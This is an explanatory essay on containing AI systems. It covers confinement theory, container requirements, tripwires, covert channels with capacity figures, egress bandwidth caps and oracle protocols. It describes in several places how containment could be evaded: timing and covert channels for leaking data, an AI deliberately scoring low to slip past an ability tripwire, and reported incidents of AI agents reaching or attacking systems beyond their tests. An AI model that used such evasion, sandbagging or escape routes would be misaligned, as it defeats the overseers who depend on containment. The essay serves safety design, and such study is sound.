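# Containing AI systems: which measures work for any architecture and which depend on the system's internal structure

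## What containing an AI system means and where the idea comes from

Containment means limiting what an AI system can reach, learn and affect by means that do not rely on the system's cooperation. Writers also call it boxing or confinement. The idea began in computer security, where engineers had to run programs they did not trust, and AI researchers adopted it once they started to worry about programs that could try to escape. Some containment measures work on any system regardless of its internals, while others work only as long as some fact about those internals holds.

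Suppose a company gives a language model the job of repairing its nightly billing run and lets it write and run code on a company machine. The model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. These probabilities depend on the input and on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. The weights are stored in a file and normally stay fixed while the model is in use. When text comes in, the computer combines it with the weights in many successive steps. The intermediate numbers, called activations, are specific to that calculation.

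A model that only turns text into text cannot act on a billing system by itself. The company also needs a program that runs in a loop. This program sends the model a description of the fault and checks the reply for a request in an agreed format, such as a request to run a few lines of code. If it finds one, it runs the code, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the model's output indicates that the job is finished. The operations that the loop program can carry out on request, such as running code, searching files, querying a database and sending mail, are called tools. The model, loop program and tools together make an agent, a system that pursues a task through a series of actions. When people say that a model deleted a file, it was the loop program or one of its tools that deleted it, in response to text the model produced. Much of containment depends on this distinction,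 because the loop program and tools are ordinary software that developers can write to refuse a request.

Some parts of the agent, called symbolic modules, apply explicit rules to discrete symbols. Examples are the interpreter that executes the code and a rule engine the company might add to reject any invoice with a negative total. Planners, theorem provers and knowledge bases are also symbolic modules. A programmer can read a symbolic module's rules line by line, which nobody can do with a file of weights.

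"Architecture" has two meanings here. A model architecture is the design of one learned model, meaning its layers of calculation and how they connect. A system architecture is the way models, tools, memory and other programs fit together in one system. A company could replace the model in its agent with one of a very different design and leave the rest of the agent unchanged.

To contain the agent, the company can run its code in a sandbox, an environment that separates the code from the host machine and from that machine's files and network. It can give the agent permission to read the billing records but not to change the payroll. It can also disconnect the machine from the internet. The hardware and software that enforce such limits are called the container, and any path for information into or out of the contained system is called a channel.

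### Containment, alignment and supervision

Suppose that during the repair the model writes code that would copy the customer list to an address outside the company. Alignment is the effort to shape what a system aims at, and if it had succeeded, the model would not have written that code. Supervision means watching what the system does and approving or stopping it. Here, an employee or a monitoring program would read the code and halt the job. With containment, the code can run, but the copy fails because the machine has no network route to the outside address. This works even if nobody notices the code, and whatever the model's aims are.

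Each of these can fail. A model can behave well in every test and still produce the bad code on an input that no test covered. A supervisor can miss the bad code or act too slowly to stop it. A container fails when its designers overlooked a path or when the software meant to close that path has a fault. Even a container without these flaws cannot prevent harm done through a path it has to leave open. If fixing the billing run requires writing to the billing database, a container that allows the fix may also allow a thousand wrong invoices.

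OpenAI used much the same division when it tightened its training environments in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) lists three safeguards: monitoring, which detects worrying behaviour; alignment, which makes harmful actions less likely; and security measures, which limit what a system can access or affect. OpenAI's own announcement lists monitoring, alignment and containment.

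In practice, one measure can combine supervision and containment. If the company's loop program holds every outgoing message until an employee approves it, the employee's judgement is supervision and the hold is containment. If the agent's code can send mail some other way, it can bypass the approval.

### From confinement to the AI box

The question of how to confine a program predates any AI system worth confining. Lampson (1973), working at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* how to stop a running program from passing information to any program except the one that called it. Lecture slides from Purdue University give the motive: a customer uses a service program and wants to be sure that it does not leak the customer's inputs. Lampson remarked that designers of protection systems mostly concerned themselves with unauthorised access, whereas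 in his problem the program is authorised to use the data but might leak it. One of his rules was that a confined program must be memoryless, since a program that keeps information between calls can pass one customer's secrets to the next caller. He also saw that a program could signal through its effect on the machine's performance. This is a covert channel, a path that was not intended to carry information.

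The program in that problem is a limited adversary because it knows only the tricks its author put into it. In the AI-box discussions of the 2000s, largely on mailing lists and websites, people instead considered a program that could think of its own tricks. They asked whether they could keep it locked in a computer and talk to it only through text.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, tested this in a role-play. He played the AI, and another person played the gatekeeper, who only had to keep refusing to release it. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, report that he talked gatekeepers into letting him out even though they stood to lose money, and that others replicated the result. Yudkowsky kept his transcripts private, so outsiders cannot check what persuaded anyone, and a handful of games between volunteers is weak evidence about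 real systems. The result does count against the assumption that a person who has decided to refuse will keep refusing, which makes the person reading an AI's output another channel that containment has to cover.

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, examined a narrower design, the oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. They reviewed the methods proposed for controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. An oracle can still affect the world through people who act on its answers.

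Yampolskiy had proposed restricting the answers further, to a small number of multiple-choice questions. Babcock and colleagues concede that this would deal with the problem of a system persuading people to release it, but it would also make the system much less useful and much harder to develop and study. They call such a measure heavy containment. Light containment takes a developer about as much effort as adopting a software library, and medium containment noticeably reduces performance or ease of development. Earlier work had concentrated on heavy containment, where theoretical guarantees are easier to obtain, but Babcock and colleagues thought that competitive projects would not accept its drawbacks. They examined what lighter containers could do, which brought the discussion back to operating systems, virtual machines and log files.

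### Six requirements for a container

The paper concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system that performs at a human-comparable level on most cognitive tasks. Babcock and colleagues begin with an idealisation. It should be possible, they hold, to interpret the operation of an AGI as a series of pure, deterministic function calls. A pure function takes its inputs, returns an output and does nothing else; a deterministic one returns the same output whenever it gets the same inputs. Programs on real computers stray from this constantly. They read things that nobody handed to them, leave things behind and depend on accidents of timing. The six requirements say which kinds of straying a container should rule out:

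1. It prevents unintended input and output channels, from an internet connection down to radio interference, deleted files still on the disk and storage that survives from one test to the next.
2. It protects logs and debugging information, so that a programmer who inspects the system sees the computation that really took place.
3. It enables reliable checks, among them tripwires, which halt the system when they detect a stated condition and which the system can neither remove nor examine in detail.
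4. It ensures reproducibility: the same inputs and the same random seed give the same run again.
5. It supports secure reset, returning the hardware to a pristine state after a test, so the system must never have the access it would need to rewrite firmware.
6. It isolates tests from one another when they run at the same time or on the same hardware.

Lampson's idea of a memoryless program reappears in the first and fifth requirements. The second, third and fourth have little to do with leaks and are there so that researchers can trust what they observe. These three explain why the paper does not accept an air gap, a physical separation from other networks, as a sufficient container. Disconnecting a computer reduces the number of channels but does not protect the integrity of the test data or hardware. In 2016 no available software met all six requirements, though the paper's view is that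 a team could build a secure container from existing techniques and a few new components.

The third item also brings some supervision into the container. A tripwire monitors the system, but it is worthless if the system can switch it off, so a boundary has to protect it.

### When the test is the danger

Babcock and colleagues describe how an AI could break out of containment without malice. They imagine a system about as capable as a very clever human, whose only objective is a high score in Super Mario Brothers. It explores the game thoroughly and treats bugs as a normal part of its world. Human players have already used bugs in the game to run their own code, which lets them set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number the score field holds. If the software around the game converts scores to a wider number format before passing them on, a higher score is possible outside the game, and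 looking for a way to get it would lead the system to the underlying machine. From there it might discover the internet and other games of Mario whose low scores it could try to raise.

The general argument is that the tests a developer runs to learn what a system can do and what it aims at may themselves be unsafe. Many different aims would give a system under test the same few subgoals: passing, even when it lacks the property being tested for; gaining control of the test environment; influencing the world beyond it, for instance by copying itself to other computers; and finding security faults that would make these things possible. A system able to act on these subgoals is dangerous to test, and the developer does not know before testing whether a given system is able and inclined to do so.

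Developers cannot solve this problem by matching the container to the system's estimated ability, because that estimate comes from the tests. The paper therefore calls for a container that stays secure even if the system is significantly more intelligent than expected. This requirement is hard to meet, and it gives developers a strong reason to prefer measures that require no knowledge of the contained system.

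How much the difficulty matters depends partly on how fast the system's capability grows. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, distinguish a soft takeoff, in which capability rises gradually, from a hard takeoff, in which it rises very rapidly after some critical point. In a soft takeoff, developers can use each test to judge how far to trust the next, although a system that surpasses its developers may still find plans that its predecessors could not. In a hard takeoff, a harmless result in one test may be almost no guide to the next. The argument also relies on the claim that most goals lead to subgoals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, which is open to doubt. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy reply that even if the claim is false, it serves as a kind of upper bound on how hard the problem could be. This is sensible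 security practice, but it leaves open how much a developer should spend on protection against the worst case.

### A tool for testing

Several people had by then called containment hopeless. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote that "confinement is intrinsically impractical", and the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that intelligence is by its nature impossible to control. Babcock and colleagues partly agree. They describe containment as a tool for developing and testing systems with more robust properties, and "not a long-term solution for AI safety". Two such properties are value learning, which means programming a system to learn what humans value and to further it, and corrigibility, which means programming it to help its makers find and fix its faults, or at least not to resist them. A system with both would need no container, but experience with software suggests that developers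 will not get these properties right on the first attempt, so containment is meant for use until they do.

On this view, containment is worth having even if Vinge is right about the long run. But the view assumes that developers can tell when the sturdier properties are in place, and to do that they rely on tests whose results the container has kept trustworthy.

Practice in 2026 partly follows the same order. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, says that one difference between research and customer use is that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes relying more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when alignment is less certain, and says that alignment and system-level controls become more important as models get broader access. It also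 warns against relying on sandboxing alone, a lesson OpenAI drew from an attack that its own agents carried out in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Containment has thus become part of the safety documentation proposed for AI training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the pillars of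 the proposal are alignment training, containment and monitoring, and it does not cover deployment.

OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration, and the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that even the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The difficulty of 2016 also remains. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines advise developers to attack their own sandboxes with checkpoints (saved copies of models in training), but make those tests "subject to a safety analysis".

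## What makes a containment measure independent of architecture

Disconnecting a computer from every network is an architecture-agnostic measure because it cuts off whatever runs there, whether that is a chess engine, a language model or a design nobody has invented yet. A detector for deceptive patterns in one model's activations is a structure-dependent measure. Another model's activations will mean something else, so that model will need its own detector.

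### The definition

Each containment measure guarantees that something cannot happen while the measure is in force, for example that no file leaves the machine over the network. The measure is architecture-agnostic if its guarantee holds for every behaviour the system could produce. It is structure-dependent if the guarantee depends on an assumption about the system's internals, such as its training objective, what its activations mean or how its parts fit together.

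More formally, let B be the set of all behaviours the system could produce in response to any inputs. An agnostic guarantee holds for every behaviour in B, while a structure-dependent guarantee holds only for B(P), the smaller set of behaviours possible for a system that satisfies the premise P. If P is false, the system may do something outside B(P), and the guarantee no longer applies.

A guarantee is architecture-agnostic if it would still hold after an adversary who had read the container's source code replaced the AI with a hostile program. Moon and Varshney (2026) formalize this idea in *Containment Verification*. They represent the AI as a procedure with no body, which may return any action its interface allows, and require the guarantee to hold for all of those actions.

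Measures that work for any architecture also rest on assumptions, but these are about the container. A disconnected computer is safe only while nobody plugs in a cable, which an inspector can check by looking at the room. The inspector would have to study the model to check the assumption behind a detector that reads its activations.

Whether a measure is independent of architecture also depends on which guarantee the developer claims. Suppose a filter halts a billing job whenever the word "delete" appears in the model's output. It does this for any system that produces text, so a guarantee that it will halt the job on that word is independent of architecture. If the developer claims that the filter prevents deletions, the guarantee depends on the model, because it holds only if the model always writes the word before deleting anything.

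Developers can often pursue the same aim with either kind of measure. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of threats and defences, describes this choice for AI programs that control physical processes. Developers can shape rewards during training, in which case safety depends on what the program has learned. Or they can run the program in a sandbox and enforce safety limits separately, which allows guarantees that do not depend on the model.

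### Technical and semantic tripwires

Babcock and colleagues made much the same distinction in their 2017 guidelines, though only for tripwires. A semantic tripwire halts a system based on the contents of its thoughts or plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers, so designing one requires detailed knowledge of the system's algorithms and data structures. A technical tripwire uses only aspects of execution that are the same whatever the algorithm, such as whether the system has modified itself or whether code is running somewhere it should not.

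They recommended working on technical tripwires because most of the algorithms that a real AGI would use did not exist yet, so nobody could say what a semantic tripwire should look for.

Their example of self-modification is hard to classify. For any program, a technical tripwire can compute a checksum of the program file, a short number that changes if the file changes, and halt the system when the number is wrong. But a commenter on *Superintelligence 13*, a set of online reading-group notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), pointed out that a system barred from its own code might still build a stronger intelligence in its stored data. In a milder case, if the billing agent keeps notes from one job to the next, its behaviour may change a lot while its weights stay the same. The guarantee that the file has not changed is therefore agnostic, but the guarantee that the system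 still works as it did when tested is structure-dependent, because it assumes that nothing outside the file shapes the system's behaviour.

### Which architecture, and where the measure acts

Whether a premise concerns the "inside" depends on where the boundary runs. Suppose the company relies on its loop program to refuse certain requests. If the boundary runs around the model, the loop program is part of the container, and the refusals work for a model of any design. If the boundary runs around the whole agent, the loop program is inside it, and the company is relying on the agent being structured so that every action goes through the loop program. The measure then depends on the system architecture but not on the model architecture. Many practical measures have this kind of dependence, which is fairly easy to accept because engineers design the system architecture themselves and can inspect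 it.

A measure can act around the whole system, between its components or inside a component. Disconnecting the billing machine acts around the whole system, while checking each request before it reaches a tool acts between components. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) proposes similar limits for every model, tool and skill that an agent can execute, including a restricted view of the files and no access to passwords or keys unless someone grants it explicitly. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) uses the term "architectural containment" for separating AI from the deterministic core of a system, isolating AI components from one another and building independent guardian systems. One of its participants wanted AI-generated code and AI-generated guardrails kept apart so that an AI would not check its own output. The activation detector and a change to the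 training objective both act inside a component.

Where a containment measure operates does not determine whether it works for any architecture. A checksum examines a file inside a component, but it treats the file only as a string of bytes, so it works for any file. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning sits between the model and its tools, yet it relies on an assumption about the model. Moon and Varshney distinguish only between methods that act on the AI and methods that act on the layer between the AI and the outside world. They put reasoning monitors in the first group, even though the monitoring program runs outside the AI. This grouping makes sense if methods are classified by what they make assumptions about rather than by where they run.

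### Five test cases

An air gap guarantees that no data passes over a network connection, whatever program is running, so it is independent of architecture. Babcock and colleagues name two weak points in their 2016 paper: developers may create unintended connections to work around technical problems, and a computer gives off radio signals that a system could vary by adjusting its computation. Because of these signals, a company that claims no information at all leaves the room must either shield the room against radio or assume that the system does not signal this way. Whether that assumption is true depends on the system. A measure that is independent of architecture often becomes dependent on it in this way, when someone claims more for the measure than the container enforces.

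A cap on output volume, enforced by a counter on the outgoing line, is also independent of architecture because it limits how much comes out, whatever system produces it. It cannot guarantee how people will act after reading the output.

Withholding information about the outside world is only partly independent of architecture. Babcock and colleagues argued that hiding things from a contained system is more feasible than keeping secrets in ordinary security work, because researchers control everything the system learns from. A guarantee that a document is not among the inputs holds for any architecture. But the company wants to know that the system has no information about the document's contents, which requires, among other things, that training has not already put that information into the weights. The training data for a model trained on a large part of the internet may have included the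 manuals for the container's own software.

The other premise is that the system cannot infer what it was not given. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, shows that this is sometimes easy to establish. Vocabulary is an accident of history, so a system cannot derive a dictionary of Chinese by reasoning from language-independent sources. But he thought that how much a system could infer from scattered samples of everyday knowledge "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". Babcock and colleagues report that others disagree about how much a system could infer from limited data. Yudkowsky speculated that a superintelligent mind could learn much of how the world works from a very small amount of data, while Dileep George, who co-founded the AI company Vicarious, argued that acquiring knowledge takes a great deal of gradual observation.

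A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning depends on the system's internal structure in two ways. The system has to write its reasoning down, which a chess engine does not do, and the written reasoning has to reflect the computation that leads to the action. Moon and Varshney argue that no current method enforces the second condition well.

With an allowlist of named tools, the loop program checks each request against the list and refuses any tool that isn't on it. This guarantees that no unlisted tool runs, whatever text the model produces. The guarantee still depends on the system architecture, because every outside effect has to go through the loop program. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* makes the same point about sandboxes in general, which work only if they mediate all relevant effects. If one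 of the listed tools is a general command line, the guarantee still holds but gives very little protection, since the model can use that tool to do nearly everything the list was meant to exclude.

A measure that works on every system may still be useful for only a few. An air gap doesn't hinder a chess engine, but it would stop an agent that answers customers' mail from doing its job. A limit of one yes-or-no answer a day would suit a system that only judges whether a conjecture is true, but would make the mail agent useless. Withholding information can also interfere with a system's purpose. A system meant to learn what people value needs information about their preferences, and Babcock and colleagues note that the same information would help it manipulate them.

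### The argument for agnostic measures

The usual argument for architecture-independent measures is that nobody knows what designs future AI systems will have, and nobody understands well what happens inside existing ones. Developers should therefore rely on measures that work regardless of a system's design or internal processes.

The argument for containment that works on unknown future designs was stronger in 2017 than it is now. Babcock and colleagues pointed out that no one knew whether a company or a university would build the first AGI, how large the team would be, or which algorithms and technologies the system would use. They wanted containment research to cover every reasonable scenario. That goal still makes sense for a standard that has to last for decades, but much less for a company that is containing its own model this year and already has the design. System architectures have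 also become more predictable. Moon and Varshney tested their approach on PocketFlow, a small agent framework, because it exposes the dispatch loop it shares with LangChain, LangGraph and related frameworks. Even so, a company may replace its model several times while keeping the same loop program, and it would rather not rebuild its containment each time.

The claim about poor understanding is better supported. Drexler's working assumption was that the content and mechanisms of advanced systems would be opaque. Knowing a model's architecture is not enough to understand it, because its behaviour also depends on the weights. Moon and Varshney cite experiments in which hidden behaviour survived safety training and others in which a model's written reasoning did not match its computation. These results show that particular premises failed in particular models. They are a good reason to distrust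 untested premises about learned components, but not premises about a rule engine whose rules a programmer can read.

A containment measure that works for any architecture still depends on conditions, because the container has its own internal structure, which people understand imperfectly. Every major virtualisation and sandboxing product that Babcock and colleagues looked at had had critical vulnerabilities discovered within the previous two years. Moon and Varshney mention a more recent example, Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let a program gain privileges it should not have had and went undiscovered for nearly a decade. They reply that a container is deterministic code, so when it fails, engineers can trace the fault and repair it. This is an advantage over a premise about learned weights, where it may be unclear even what a repair would consist of. But their argument is about how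 well people can check a premise, and some premises about a system's structure could be easier to check than some containers.

The argument also covers only part of the harm a system can do. Sending data to a forbidden address means crossing a boundary where a program can check it, but misleading the person who reads an answer does not. Moon and Varshney therefore place truthfulness and manipulation outside the scope of their method, and recommend combining it with methods that act on the model. The three steps together support using architecture-agnostic measures first for every harm that has to cross a boundary, but not relying on them alone.

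### Independence of design is not independence of capability

An agnostic guarantee covers every behaviour in B, including behaviours that only an extremely capable system would find. If the guarantee is true, the system's intelligence makes no difference. If the container has a flaw, at least one behaviour in B breaks the guarantee, and containment depends on the system not finding it. A flawed sandbox may contain a weak language model, a weak planner and a weak system of some unknown type, but fail against a strong version of any of them. Tests on many different weak systems would make the sandbox look independent of architecture, but only because none of them was capable enough to find the flaw.

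*Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018) defines a proposal as robust to scaling up if it does not depend on the system's power being limited. One example of failure is a system that has an incentive to do one thing, with restrictions added to steer it towards doing that thing in a way its makers like. When the system becomes more capable, it finds a way around the restrictions. Garrabrant also defines a design as robust to relative scale if it does not rely on its parts being about equally powerful. If one part proposes plans and another checks them for problems, a much stronger proposer may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. This applies directly to monitors of any architecture.

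Researchers disagree about how much a system's capability matters. Babcock and colleagues saw no reason to think that any existing sandbox could withstand an intelligence greater than a human's, or ever would. Moon and Varshney claim that their guarantee does not weaken as capability grows. The two positions are compatible because the guarantee covers only actions that pass through the interface they verified, not the operating system and hardware underneath, where Babcock and colleagues expected the trouble. Moon and Varshney also acknowledge that, in deployment, an effect may bypass the interface or the policy may fail to capture what its writers intended. A more capable system is more likely to find either gap.

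A guarantee can also depend entirely on a component's structure and not on its capability. For example, a rule engine with no instruction for sending mail cannot send mail, however fast it runs and however many rules it has.

### Bostrom's four kinds of capability control

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* sorts the ways of limiting what an AI can do into boxing, incentive methods, stunting and tripwires. The philosopher John Danaher summarised them for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Bostrom was interested in how each method might fail against a superintelligence, and his categories do not correspond exactly to the distinction between architecture-agnostic and structure-dependent measures.

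| Method | Example | Premise about the inside |
|---|---|---|
| Physical boxing | A shielded room without a network | None |
| Informational boxing | Yes-or-no answers over a text line | None |
| Incentive methods | Reward tokens that the AI wants above all | The AI has a final goal of the right form and pursues it consistently |
| Stunting by hardware | Slow processors, little memory | None for the limit on speed; a link between speed and ability for anything more |
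| Stunting by data | Facts about peptide chemistry only | The AI cannot infer much else from them |
| Behavioural tripwire | Shutdown on an attempted radio signal | None |
| Ability tripwire | Shutdown when test scores pass a threshold | The AI shows its full ability in tests |
| Content tripwire | Shutdown when the AI's representation of its values changes | Developers can locate and read that representation |

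Incentive methods depend on the AI's internal structure more than any of the others, as Bostrom's example shows. The AI's final goal is to receive cryptographic tokens, strings of numbers that its makers generate in advance and destroy if it tries to seize them. The first token gives it 99% of the utility it could ever have, the second gives 99% of what remains, and so on. If U is the utility still available at some point, the next token is worth 0.99U and all later tokens together are worth at most 0.01U. Bostrom supposes that the AI has at least a 2% risk of losing the next token if it defects, and less than a 1% risk if it cooperates. Defecting then gives it an expected utility of at most 0.98 × 0.99U + 0.01U, which is 0.9802U. Cooperating throughout gives it more than 0.99U, so it cooperates.

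The calculation is correct for an agent that has this utility function and maximises it. Nobody writes such a function into a language model, so developers would first have to show that training had produced one. According to IEET, Bostrom had doubts even about an AI that maximised such a function. It might distrust the people who hand out the tokens, or fear that they would become incapacitated, and take dangerous precautions to secure its supply.

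It is hard to know how much to stunt an AI, for example by running it on slow processors. Bostrom worried that a system stunted too much would be just ordinary software, while one stunted too little could overcome its handicap. A developer can verify that the processors are slow without knowing anything about the AI that runs on them. But how slow they must be to make the AI safe depends on its design, since an efficient design might do on slow hardware what a wasteful one does on fast hardware.

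Behavioural and content tripwires correspond closely to the technical and semantic tripwires of Babcock and colleagues. Ability tripwires fit neither category well. Anyone can test any system and switch it off if it scores too high, without knowing its algorithms. But the score is evidence of ability only if the system is trying, and a system that aims to avoid being switched off has a reason to score low.

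## Restricting what goes in and out

A developer can control the channels into and out of a system without knowing anything about its internal structure. Closing every channel would give the strongest guarantee but make the system unusable, so most containers leave some channels open and limit what can pass through them. To judge such a limit, a developer has to find the channels and work out how much information each one can carry.

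### Three classes of channel

Lampson sorted leaks from a confined program into three classes. A storage channel is anything the program can write and an outsider can read, either at once or later. A permanent file is one example, and so is a temporary file if the outsider reads it before the program deletes it. A legitimate channel is an output the program is supposed to have. Lampson's example was the bill for a computing service, which the service's owner has to see. The program could encode a message in the bill by changing it by a few cents. Covert channels are all the remaining routes, such as the load the program puts on the machine. Some of these are timing channels, which Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* describes as conveying information by when something happens rather than what happens.

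The company's billing agent has channels of every class. It could leave customer data in its notes, hide data in the wording of invoices, or encode data in the timing of its database queries, which another program on the machine can measure.

Lampson thought storage channels were fairly easy to block once found. Finding them is harder, because even a rule meant to protect files can be used to store a bit. If the operating system won't let anyone change a file while another program is reading it, a confined program can signal to an outsider by opening or closing the file. Lampson's remedy was to let the confined program go on reading a private copy, so that the outsider notices no difference.

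Lampson proposed masking for legitimate and covert channels, so that the caller, not the confined program, decides what goes into the channel. For a legitimate channel such as the bill, the customer can calculate the amount from a published price list, and the service can refuse the job. The load on the machine, a covert channel, is harder to mask because the operating system has to slow the program down or add unnecessary disk accesses until the load matches what the caller specified. According to the Purdue University slides, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 comment that closing storage and legitimate channels reduces efficiency only a little, whereas closing covert channels carries an unreasonable performance penalty. Lampson had already suggested a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to leave the covert channel open and limit its capacity.

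He also saw that if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the customer must confine that one too. For example, if the billing agent looks up postcodes through an outside service that records every query, data can leave the container in those queries, however tightly the company limits the agent's other traffic.

A calculation of capacity covers only the channels that someone has identified, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He was worried about subtle paths, but developers also miss ordinary ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The models reached the internet because another organisation's test environment was misconfigured.

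### How much a channel can carry

A bit is the information in a choice between two alternatives, such as yes or no. If a system can give any one of N answers, its answer carries at most log₂ N bits, so a choice among 1,000 answers carries at most about 10 bits. A series of k such answers carries at most k log₂ N bits. A continuous line carries at most its rate in bits per second multiplied by the number of seconds it is open.

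N has to include every outcome the receiver can tell apart. If the system can also stay silent, a yes-or-no question has three outcomes and carries up to 1.6 bits. If the answer can arrive at any point in a ten-second window and the receiver can time it to the nearest millisecond, there are 10,000 possible arrival times, and the timing alone can carry 13 bits. A container can remove these extra bits by masking the legitimate channel, which means releasing some answer at the same fixed moment every time.

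Noise reduces capacity but does not remove it. Lampson pointed out that, with suitable coding, a program can send information reliably through any nonzero effect it has on the machine, however small. Suppose a program sends 1,000 signals a second by varying the load, and the receiver misreads 45% of them at random. Each signal then carries 1 − H(p) bits, where p is the error rate and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). With p = 0.45, H(p) is about 0.993, so each signal carries about 0.007 bits and the whole channel about 7 bits a second.

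Suppose a company caps its outgoing line at 100 kB (100,000 bytes) a second. The company has three things worth stealing behind that cap: a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each, the rule base of a symbolic module, and a credential (a password or key to another system).

| What leaves | Size | Through the capped line | Through the noisy covert channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 TB | 116 days | 35,000 years |
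| Rule base | 10 MB | 100 seconds | 128 days |
| Credential | 1 kB | 0.01 seconds | 18 minutes |

The cap on the rate of outgoing data works for any architecture, but it protects only large systems, so its value depends on the architecture. Stealing a neural network with a trillion weights would take nearly four months, giving the company time to notice, while stealing a system that consists mostly of explicit rules would take less than two minutes.

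### Caps on outgoing data in practice

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has applied this reasoning. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes its safeguards for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. The security measures include what Anthropic then called preliminary egress bandwidth controls, which restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold model weights. Anthropic considered these controls more unusual and experimental than most of the other measures, which followed the established practice of security-conscious organisations. Anthropic's announcement explains that the controls make the large size of the weights a security advantage. Anthropic aimed for limits so low that a thief could hardly take the weights before someone noticed, even after compromising much of the company's other security. Setting the limits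 also forced Anthropic to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect intrusions.

The protection a cap gives therefore depends on how quickly defenders notice a theft and respond. If the limit is R bytes a second and they take D seconds, they can lose up to R × D bytes. With a limit of 100 kB a second and a response within a day, that is 8.6 GB. A thief would get less than 1% of the terabyte of weights, but could take all of a small model with seven billion weights stored at half a byte each. The limit also has to apply to all machines combined, because a hundred machines each sending 100 kB a second could send out a terabyte in 28 hours.

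Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists egress controls first among ten notable security controls and gives the size of the weights as several terabytes. Anthropic claims that the controls make large-scale theft slower and easier to detect, not that they prevent it. The programme does not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown software flaws. A model that could find such flaws itself would resemble these excluded attackers, at least if it attacked the software that enforces the egress limits. A security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that the company's next risk report still listed the egress limits among the ten controls. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the egress limits are one of them.

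Anthropic said in 2025 that it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection. In May 2026, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* said that early discussions had left the company sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon. It had also built a prototype that checks whether outputs really come from a particular set of weights. This check could expose a thief who disguised stolen data as a model's output, but it would miss a message the model composed itself, since that output does come from the weights.

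Someone can copy part of a model's ability without taking its weights by training a second model on its outputs, which is called distillation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts a distillation attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and makes the second model better at high-risk tasks. At 100 kB each, 10,000 transcripts would pass through the example's cap in under three hours. Anthropic reduces the information in each transcript by having a small model replace much of the text that the main model produces between tool uses with a shorter paraphrase. When Anthropic trained models on the resulting transcripts, the models gained clearly less in coding and cyber-attack skills, but the results in biology were mixed. The company described the defence as not yet highly robust against deliberate attempts to get round it.

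Rewriting can also destroy messages hidden in an output. Babcock and colleagues had suggested adding noise to a system's intended outputs for this reason. How much noise an output can tolerate depends on its use. A paraphrase of a progress report may keep everything that matters, but changing a few symbols in a program may stop it from running.

Bandwidth caps do little to protect small secrets such as access keys, because a key is a short string of characters and no usable cap would noticeably delay its theft. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how, in April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. The key gave them access to the unreleased Mythos Preview, among other models, for about two weeks, but they did not obtain any weights. Keeping credentials out of the contained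 system is more effective than capping bandwidth.

### Systems that may only answer questions

A cap on the output rate low enough to prevent the theft of a terabyte of data still lets a persuasive letter through in a fraction of a second. To control what people read, a developer has to restrict the form of the output as well as its volume. The mildest such restriction is an oracle that only answers questions, and its weak point is the people who read the answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* lists the dangers to them as traps, social engineering (manipulation that gets people to break their own security rules) and dependence on the oracle.

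Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposed a stricter protocol and claimed only that it might delay the harm from a superintelligence while letting people benefit from it. Babcock and colleagues credit him with the idea of "safe questions" and with classifying levels of communication by how much information they share. In the strictest arrangement they describe, the system answers a small number of yes-or-no questions, and the container securely shuffles the answers before anyone sees them. The system then can't spell out a message across the answers, because it doesn't control the order in which a reader sees them. But a reader who sorts the answers back into the order of the questions recovers all the information. The protocol therefore also depends on keeping the number of questions small, since about 800 answers with 1,000 options each would be enough to convey the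 1 kB credential.

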